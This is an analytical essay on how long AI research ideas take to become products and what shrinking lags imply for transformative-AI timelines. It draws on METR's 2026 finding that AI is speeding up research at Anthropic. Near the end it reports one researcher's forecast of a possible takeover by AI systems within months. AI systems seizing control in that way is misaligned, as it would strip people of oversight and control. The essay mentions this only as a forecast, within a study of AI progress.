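**Learning from human preferences.** The lag from the June 2017 paper is 4.6 years to January 2022, when OpenAI made its improved language models the default for paying customers, or 5.5 years to ChatGPT. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* dates the method to OpenAI's paper on those models. That start date gives a negative lag, because OpenAI published the paper in March 2022, after the models had become the default.

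**Chain of thought.** In January 2022, Google researchers showed that language models solve more problems if the prompt contains examples worked out step by step. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, a lag of 2.6 years. But GPT-3's customers could use such prompts the day the paper appeared. The Freethink essay traces the training behind reasoning models to methods from 1992, which would make o1's lag 32 years.

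Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, dates multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once, to April 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of it in DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. A loose group of online enthusiasts introduced Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, in October 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified form of Muon to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025.

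The last column of the table gives the longest lag each idea could have had if its first product had appeared in December 2026.

| Idea | Published | First product | Lag, years | Longest possible, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997 | Google Voice transcription, 2015 | 18 | 29 |
| Diffusion for images | March 2015 | DALL·E beta, July 2022 | 7.4 | 11.7 |
| Human preferences | June 2017 | OpenAI's language models, January 2022 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
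| Diffusion for text | February 2021 | Mercury, February 2025 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain of thought | January 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

### Why the recent lags have to be short

The lags in the table fall from 18 years to less than one, but right truncation alone could produce this pattern. We can't yet observe a 20-year lag for an idea from 2017, or even a three-year lag for one from 2024.

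If AI ideas were always equally likely to take any length of time from zero to 30 years to come into use, a list of the ideas in use in 2026 would show an average lag of 15 years for those from 1996, 5 years for those from 2016 and 1 year for those from 2024. Within each group, the lags would be spread evenly between zero and the time available. The averages would fall along a straight line that reaches zero in 2026, the year the list was made. A list made in 2040 would give a line that reaches zero in 2040.

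The seven real lags look much like this. On average, the ideas took about half the time available, and a least-squares line through their lags reaches zero in early 2026. A speed-up would also make recent lags short, so the table is consistent with either a speed-up or no change.

Ideas that nobody used are also missing. In October 2017, four months after the transformer paper, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published capsule networks, a proposed alternative to the usual design for recognising images. Capsule networks never caught on commercially, so a complete list of ideas from 2017 would include them as an unfinished lag of more than nine years.

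### Larger collections of dates

Barnett's paper comes closest to a systematic list, covering 36 innovations used to train two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, the median innovation was 2.6 years old. The middle half were between about one and five years old, and the oldest was almost 11.

These ages are upper limits on the innovation lag, since other products had used many of the ideas earlier. For example, the transformer counts as seven and a half years old, although Google had used one in its search engine since 2019. But the start dates can also be too late. Barnett dates byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces, to its use in translation in 2015, but it was published in 1994 as a way to compress files. Backpropagation isn't on the list, though both models depend on it.

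The list can't show whether lags are falling either. Every lag is measured to the same date in December 2024, so an innovation published a year later always has a lag exactly a year shorter. This is the reverse of the problem with Wissner-Gross's data, where the start dates are close together and the lags rise.

Barnett's data do suggest why many of the ages are low. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and most were improvements to a kind of model that companies were already building. An idea like that has few complements to wait for. That may be changing, because the computation used to develop a typical new idea grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the cost of computing fell. (This excludes the quarter of innovations that needed almost no computation.)

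Other studies follow far more papers but measure the lag only until a patent or a piece of public code. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (Cinus, Septiandri and colleagues, 2025) tracked 200,000 papers published between 1980 and 2022. Using survival analysis, the family of methods that includes duration models, it found a lag of 10 to 15 years for patents, and about 5 years for code repositories in computer vision and language processing. Only 4% of AI papers reached patents and 18% reached repositories, so a list of successful ideas leaves out most research.

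The measured lag depends on the choice of endpoint here too. For papers on responsible AI (subjects such as fairness and privacy), *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) reports an average lag of more than eight years to a patent but only one year to a code repository. Neither endpoint is a product launch. Researchers can post code the day they finish a paper, and a company can sell a product for years without any patent that cites the underlying research.

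Some of these lags have been growing. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), a study of research on how people use computers, found that patents were citing older and older papers. For science as a whole, it cites a rise in the average gap between a patent and the research the patent cites, from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. Better databases, which make old papers easier to find, may explain part of the increase. Still, it is a counterexample to the idea that every interval between research and its use is shrinking.

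### Scoring the fitted curves

Backpropagation and the transformer can be used to check the curves fitted earlier, since neither was used to fit them. The table gives two measured lags for each case because Lynn's definition ends the lag at a product launch, but the best-known end dates for AI are not product launches.

| | Backpropagation, 1986, years | Transformer, 2017, years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured to AlexNet or ChatGPT | 26 | 5.5 |
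| Measured to first commercial use | 10 | 2.4 |
| Straight line through Lynn's averages | 0.3 | −13.3 |
| Exponential through Lynn's averages | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Worldwide curve from Fink and colleagues | 12.3 | 8.7 |

The straight line predicts lags poorly whichever dates are used. It implies that backpropagation should have reached the market about four months after the 1986 paper, and it gives a negative lag for every idea published after 1987, including all seven in the earlier table.

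The exponential curve predicts the transformer's 5.5-year lag to within a year but underestimates backpropagation's 26-year lag by almost 18 years. Most of that miss comes from using AlexNet as the endpoint. With a commercial endpoint, the bank's cheque reader in 1996, backpropagation's lag is 10 years, less than two years more than the curve predicts. The transformer fits less well with a commercial endpoint, because its lag is then 2.4 years, only about half the prediction.

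Battelle's nine innovations give a rough idea of how much lags normally vary between products, which helps in judging how much a miss should count. If AI lags vary as much around Lynn's exponential, about 95% of them should be within a factor of 2.8 of it. The range is roughly 3 to 23 years for an idea from 1986 and 1.7 to 13 years for one from 2017. Backpropagation's 26 years is just outside its range, and the other three measured lags are inside theirs.

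The transformer could hardly have failed this test. Its lag could be at most 9.5 years by December 2026, so only a lag under 1.7 years would have fallen outside the range. Also, nobody would have chosen it as a test case if it still had no product.

The pattern is clearer in the other AI cases, where the exponential gives lags that are too short for the older ideas and too long for the recent ones. It gives 7 to 9 years for Wissner-Gross's six algorithms, which took 10 to 25, and 6.7 years for LSTM, which took 18. For the four ideas published since 2021, it gives just over 4 years each, and all four took less. The exponential therefore falls too slowly to match these cases. However, the way people choose cases would produce the same pattern, because old algorithms get chosen for late successes and recent ones have only had time for early successes.

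### Why the worldwide curve is a poor test

Fink and colleagues' curve predicts a lag of 12.3 years for backpropagation, the closest of the fitted curves to the measured 26. But the curve describes adoption lags, while the AI lags here end with a single product or contest, so a close match would be partly luck. The curve also allows for wide variation, with 95% of individual lags for a technology from 1986 falling between about 3 and 50 years. All four measured AI lags are within its ranges.

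Data on ChatGPT's use are closer to what the curve measures. If we count from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, as Fink and colleagues count from launch for mobile networks, the curve predicts an average adoption lag of 8.2 years. But Fink and colleagues report that the US share of traffic to generative AI tools fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% within a month, as people in many other countries began using them, and that ChatGPT alone had roughly 500 million users a month by mid-2023.

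Traffic shares don't give an arrival date for each country, but in many countries the lag was clearly weeks or months. This is good evidence that a finished AI product can spread quickly, but weak evidence of how long the next idea will take to become a product.

### A line through the two AI cases

A forecaster might give up on curves from other technologies and use only the two AI lags:

1. The lag was 26 years for 1986 and 5.5 years for 2017, a fall of 20.5 years over 31 years.
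2. The slope is −20.5 ÷ 31, or about −0.66 years per year.
3. At that rate, the remaining 5.5 years disappear in 5.5 ÷ 0.66, or about 8.3 years.
4. The line reaches zero in about 2025.

By this calculation, AI ideas now become products immediately, and the lag for an idea from 2026 is about negative five months, which is impossible.

The line also predicts lags of 18.7 years for LSTM, 6.8 for diffusion images and 2.2 for chain of thought, close to the measured 18, 7.4 and 2.6. But right truncation would produce this fit even if lags had never changed. In the imaginary world above, the line always reaches zero in the year the list is made. With the real data, both the two-case line and the line through all seven ideas reach zero within about two years of the present.

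A straight line can pass exactly through any two points with different dates, so a perfect fit here is not evidence that the trend is straight. An exponential curve also fits both points exactly. It halves every 14 years and gives a lag of 3.5 years for an idea from 2026.

The choice of start dates affects the zero date more than the choice of endpoints. Using the lags to first commercial use, 10 and 2.4 years, gives a zero date of about 2027. Measuring instead from Linnainmaa's thesis in 1970 and Schmidhuber's related networks in 1991 gives lags to first commercial use of 26 and 29 years, so the line rises and never reaches zero.

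Both AI lags rule out the straight line through Lynn's averages. They can't confirm the exponential, because several other curves fit about as well. For example, a curve through Lynn's averages with a floor of 5 years predicts a lag of 7.2 years for 2017, while the curve without a floor predicts 4.7. The actual lag from the transformer to ChatGPT was 5.5 years, and chance could easily explain its difference from either prediction.

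A better test would choose the ideas before anyone knew which would succeed. For example, researchers could take the most-cited AI papers of 2017 and record when each idea was first used commercially, counting those not yet used as unfinished. They could do the same for 1997 and compare only the first nine years after publication. If more of the 2017 ideas had reached customers in that time, it would be evidence of a speed-up.

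## Whether short lags mean transformative AI is near

An innovation lag starts when somebody has an idea. If the lag were zero, companies would use each idea as soon as somebody had it, but new ideas wouldn't come any sooner. If transformative AI needs an idea that researchers won't find for 30 years, it is at least 30 years away, however fast companies turn ideas into products.

### The wait before the lag

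Let T be the number of years until transformative AI. Then

T = W + L

W is the waiting time for missing ideas, the years until researchers find the last idea that transformative AI needs. L is the years from that last idea to transformative use. The table gives T for a few values of each:

| | L = 0 | L = 5 | L = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| W = 2 | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| W = 10 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
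| W = 30 | 30 | 35 | 55 |

Suppose a forecaster assumes a lag of five years and then learns that it is zero. If W is 30, the forecast falls from 35 years to 30, a cut of 14%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast that long. If W is 2, it falls from 7 years to 2, a cut of 71%. Removing a 25-year lag would matter in every row, but if W is 30, the remaining wait would still be 30 years.

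Lag data can't be used to estimate W, because every lag is measured from an idea someone has already had. Knowing in 1986 exactly how long backpropagation would take to reach customers would not have let anyone predict that the transformer was 31 years away.

L is also longer than the lags that Lynn and the others measured, because it includes both the innovation lag and the years from launch to wide effect. The evidence on shrinking innovation lags doesn't cover the years after launch.

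The formula works for averages but generally not for medians, which forecasters usually give. If W averages 10 years and L averages 5, and both follow exponential distributions, their medians are 6.9 and 3.5 years. These add up to 10.4 years, but the median of T is 12.3. A forecaster who adds a median wait to a median lag will therefore tend to get a date that is too early.

Shorter lags save the most time when one idea must become a working system before the next can be useful. Learning from human preferences, for example, had little use in text until GPT-3 existed. Suppose transformative AI needs three more ideas, and each takes four years to find once the previous one is in use. With a five-year lag after each idea, the total is 3 × (4 + 5) = 27 years. With no lag it is 12 years, and it can't be less because the searches still take that long. Ten of the 15 years saved fall within W, because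 the first two lags delay the search for the last idea. A forecaster who treats W as fixed will miss this.

### If the ideas are already in hand

The argument from short lags is simplest if W is zero. Suppose the transformer was the last idea transformative AI needed, and the rest is a matter of bigger models, more data and better products. A short lag then means that transformative AI should come soon after 2017. But the transformer paper is 9.5 years old as of December 2026, so a short lag also makes it harder to explain why transformative AI isn't here yet.

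Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false.

1. Start with even odds that the transformer suffices.
2. Suppose lags to transformative use average 5 years and follow an exponential distribution. If the transformer suffices, the chance of still waiting after 9.5 years is e^(−9.5/5), or 15%.
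3. If the transformer does not suffice, and the missing idea hasn't turned up, the chance of still waiting is 100%.
4. The odds go from 1:1 to 15:100, so belief that the transformer suffices falls from 50% to 15 ÷ 115, or about 13%.

If lags average 25 years, the chance of still waiting is 68%, and belief that the ideas already exist falls only to about 41%. Someone who thinks lags are short therefore has more reason to doubt that the ideas already exist.

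This doesn't make short lags a reason to expect a later date overall. If the transformer does suffice, a short average lag also means that the rest of the wait should be short. The two effects nearly cancel over the next five years:

| Average lag, years | Chance of still waiting if the transformer suffices | Belief that it suffices | Chance of transformative AI from it within 5 years | Within 10 years |
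|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| 10 | 39% | 28% | 11% | 18% |
| 25 | 68% | 41% | 7% | 13% |

Cutting the average lag from 25 years to 5 raises the chance of arrival within five years by about one percentage point and lowers the chance within ten years by two. The chances are highest in the middle row, because with a 10-year average the wait so far is unsurprising and arrival soon is still fairly likely.

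These figures depend on the starting odds and on the spread of lags. Someone who began 90% sure that the transformer suffices would still be 57% sure with the 5-year average and 86% sure with the 25-year one. The figures also assume an exponential distribution, in which lags vary widely. If every lag were exactly 5 years, confidence would have dropped to zero in 2022, while with lags of exactly 25 years the wait so far would be no evidence.

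One reply is that the clock should start later. Suppose the last idea needed was to train models to reason by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o1. Only about 2.2 years have passed since o1's release in September 2024, so belief falls from 50% to just 39% with the short average and 48% with the long one. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the transformer alone was not enough and that W was about seven years in 2017. Someone who thought in 2017 that all the ideas were in hand would have been wrong, and could be wrong again about o1. Restarting the clock with every new method would also make the claim impossible to refute.

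Another reply is that part of the transformation may already have happened. Step 2 assumes that transformative AI has either arrived or not, but the industrial revolution took decades, and an observer in its first decade would have struggled to say whether it had begun. On this view, the evidence includes everything AI did in those 9.5 years as well as the fact that its effects are still too small. To return to 50% belief that the transformer suffices, someone who assumes the 5-year average would need that record to be 6.7 times as likely if the transformer suffices as if it doesn't. Someone who assumes the 25-year average would need it to be only 1.5 times as likely. How much AI's recent progress favours either possibility is a matter of judgement, since impressive models could exist in both cases.

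The 5-year average may also be the wrong one to use here. It resembles the time from the transformer to ChatGPT, which was a product launch. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, the 25-year row is a closer match, and the long wait is only weak evidence against the transformer. But anyone who argues this can no longer use a near-zero lag to argue that transformative AI is close.

### Whether AI is shortening the search for ideas

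Nobody can measure W directly, because that would require knowing which ideas are missing. But researchers can measure whether AI research is getting faster. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings on the AI company Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on a single scale. Since October 2025, those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval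 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

If ideas now arrive faster in the same proportion, W shrinks. The next table converts years of research at the old pace into calendar years:

| Research needed at the old pace, years | Pace stays at 1.4 times | Pace stays at 1.9 times | Pace starts at 2 times and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
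| 10 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 3.5 |

A constant speed-up shortens a 30-year wait only to about 16 years. To shorten it to a few years, the speed-up has to keep growing. That possibility worries Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

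The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method used to analyse the test scores. The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. The share of the speed-up due to AI is even less certain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence for it.

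Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a large effect. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

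By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

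Both accounts could be accurate, since the companies may use AI differently and measure progress with different indexes. DeepMind assessed itself, while outsiders assessed Anthropic, but only Anthropic had a say in what those outsiders could publish. In an interview published on 29 November, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with October's report of no significant speed-up, unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he meant that AI's help only kept progress on its usual trend.

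A company can also write much more code without making discoveries much faster. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, someone who spends half their time on it can at most double their output, even if coding becomes instant. But Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, uses bottlenecks to argue for a larger speedup. Linch reasons that AI doesn't by itself supply more chips or data, and research has diminishing returns, so if overall progress doubled anyway, AI must have made the research work much more than twice as fast.

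Linch's argument makes the speed-up look more impressive, but it also suggests that computing power could limit it. Barnett found that the computation used to develop a typical new idea was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the missing ideas need large experiments, researchers who think ten times faster will spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

The biggest doubt for W is whether scores on well-specified tasks have much to do with missing ideas. An AI can practise coding and mathematics millions of times because a computer can check each answer, but there is no such quick check for choosing a new research direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's attempt to test both abilities. On mostly software tasks, the length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. But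 when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, so this gap may be temporary. For now, the evidence is strongest for research that improves known methods. If W consists of an idea as unexpected as the transformer, doubling benchmark progress might halve W or barely shorten it.

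Faster research also makes L more important. Suppose W and L are both 10 years at the old pace. If AI makes the search for ideas ten times faster but leaves L unchanged, T falls from 20 years to 11, and 10 of those 11 years are lag.

### From launch to first use

In WIPO's data, the lag between a technology's launch and its adoption seems to have almost disappeared. WIPO's chart of adoption lags since 1750 ends with generative AI, just after mobile networks, with a lag close to zero. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, while the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world.

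The generative AI point did not come from the same calculation as the others. The working paper by Fink and colleagues, which WIPO gives as the source of the chart, lists 31 technologies and ends with 4G. In their chapter of the WIPO report, they say they left generative AI out of the analysis because it is too recent to have the long-run data they need.

The ChatGPT point is also low because of the date chosen for the invention. Counting from ChatGPT's release treats the invention and the first product as the same event, which leaves no time between them. Counting from the transformer paper would add 5.5 years, and counting from GPT-3's release in June 2020 would add about 2.5. For solar power, by contrast, WIPO starts counting from a laboratory cell in 1954. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the near-zero lag shows that a free website can reach the world in days once it is built.

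WIPO's other comparisons also mix measures. WIPO's *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* compares ChatGPT's 500 million users "within months" with 117 years for steamships. The first figure is the time from launch to a given number of users, and the second is an average adoption lag. According to WIPO's press release, the step from scientific discovery to innovation still takes roughly a decade on average.

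The dates vary even for ChatGPT. Tang (2026), in *Foreword*, says it reached 100 million users in a month, while Liu and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, say two months. Liu and Wang also date the 500 million monthly users to April 2024, while Fink and colleagues, who cite a later version of the same work, give mid-2023. Adoption was very fast by historical standards on either date, and both sources put the total at about an eighth of the world's workforce. But people who visit a website once a month may not have changed how they work.

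### From use to output

If fast uptake meant fast economic change, the effects should be easiest to find among programmers, who were early and heavy users of AI. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion to releases.

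One possible reason that releases grew less than code output is that people still have to review the code, decide what to build and find buyers, and these steps didn't speed up as much. Some of the extra code may also have been for work that wasn't worth doing before. However, release counts miss improvements in quality, such as when a company uses AI to fix old bugs.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on something closer to complete jobs, using real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen months later, and about 21% for two other leading models.

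This is a very large improvement, and it weakens any claim that AI can't do economically useful work from start to finish. But the best model's work still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. A client who can't tell in advance which projects will fail has to check all of them, which uses up part of the saving. The index also covers only work that people can deliver as files over the internet, which excludes nursing, construction and much of management.

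National statistics show little effect from AI so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain is about 0.6%. These gains come from investing in AI and would exist even if nobody found the finished data centres useful. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

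For comparison, Fink and colleagues say world income per person has grown more than tenfold since the industrial revolution. That growth took over two centuries and averaged only a little more than 1% a year, so small annual effects can add up to a transformation over a long time. Transformative AI within a few years would require effects far larger than those Furman finds.

### How slow the spread could be

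The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades. They separate four steps: inventing a method, building applications with it, individuals adopting those applications, and organisations changing how they work. Progress in the first step can be very fast without speeding up the last.

The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Companies would have to make similar discoveries about AI, and one company's experiments only partly help another.

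Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when independent researchers examined it in use. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators want evidence from real patients before they trust the next tool, even if it is more capable.

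Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of user counts. They point out that about 40% of US adults in a 2024 survey had used generative AI, but that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, disputes the analogy between AI and technologies like the electric motor. He compares AI to skilled immigrants, who also enter an economy from outside, yet nobody has to redesign a factory for them. They find out what an employer needs, learn the local procedures and start work. An AI that could do everything such a person does would integrate itself the same way. Factory owners took so long to reorganize around electric motors because the motors couldn't suggest a better layout.

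Byrnes's reply seems right about an AI with all those abilities. It's less clear how far it applies to current systems, which may be excellent at a task and still need someone to define it, supply the context and check the result. The Remote Labor Index offers a partial test, because freelance clients already send projects to strangers over the internet and wouldn't need to reorganise to send them to an AI. If the best score approaches 100% but spending on human freelancers stays high for years, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. If clients switch to AI rapidly, that would favour Byrnes, at least for work of this kind.

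Another reply is that the rest of the economy may not matter at first. AI companies write their own software, own the computers and need nobody's permission to change how they work, so they can automate their research while hospitals are still studying the last generation of tools. If that produces much more capable AI, the slow adoption of today's models is weak evidence about how quickly later ones will be adopted. The METR results are evidence against the slow view because they describe a large effect at a company that adopted AI early. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks.

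Businesses are also paying more for AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. He argues that prices probably understate the value to customers because competition is fierce. Revenue is better evidence than a count of visitors, because customers who pay more each year presumably get something for it. But revenue that starts small can grow this fast for several years before it is large relative to the economy.

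Cotra (2026) thinks this disagreement now matters more than the date of any particular AI system. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra observes that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect artificial general intelligence soon but think AI will take much longer to transform the physical world. In the terms used here, they expect a small W and a large L. Cotra proposes a question to bring out the difference. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in one calendar year? An answer of two implies a large L even after such an advance in AI, because experiments and factories would still limit the speed of progress, while an answer of fifty implies a small L.

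### What recent forecasts rely on

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the METR assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) collects their views in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. In his earlier article on the assessment, he quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

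These forecasts don't need a historical trend in innovation lags. They depend on AI doing more of the research, which would reduce W, and on the results taking effect quickly. If AI research stopped accelerating, the forecasts would fail even with a lag of zero.

These forecasts also don't all predict the same event. Superintelligence, automated research and a takeover are different from an economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution, although any of them might lead to one. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that when a forecast is only a few years long, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple it. She defines AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. A much earlier milestone is when AI could make any progress at all without them. Someone could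 expect the earlier milestone next year and transformative AI in twenty years without contradiction.

Byrnes comes closest to arguing from a short lag. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he says that the most powerful kind of AI will require a different approach from language models, one that researchers have yet to work out. He rejects the conclusion that such AI must be decades away, partly because language models themselves went from a minor research topic to the centre of the field within several years. A new approach could rise just as fast, so its lack of impressive results today is no reason for complacency.

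This is a good argument against anyone who is sure that transformative AI is far off. If L could be seven years or less for an approach that nobody is using yet, a forecaster can't rule out a short T just by looking at current products. It is a weaker argument for expecting a short T. People remember the rise of language models because they succeeded, whereas capsule networks, which appeared the same year as the transformer, never took off. The seven years also start after the transformer appeared, so they leave out the long wait for the transformer itself. For an approach that nobody is using yet, that wait is W, which may already be over or may last decades more.
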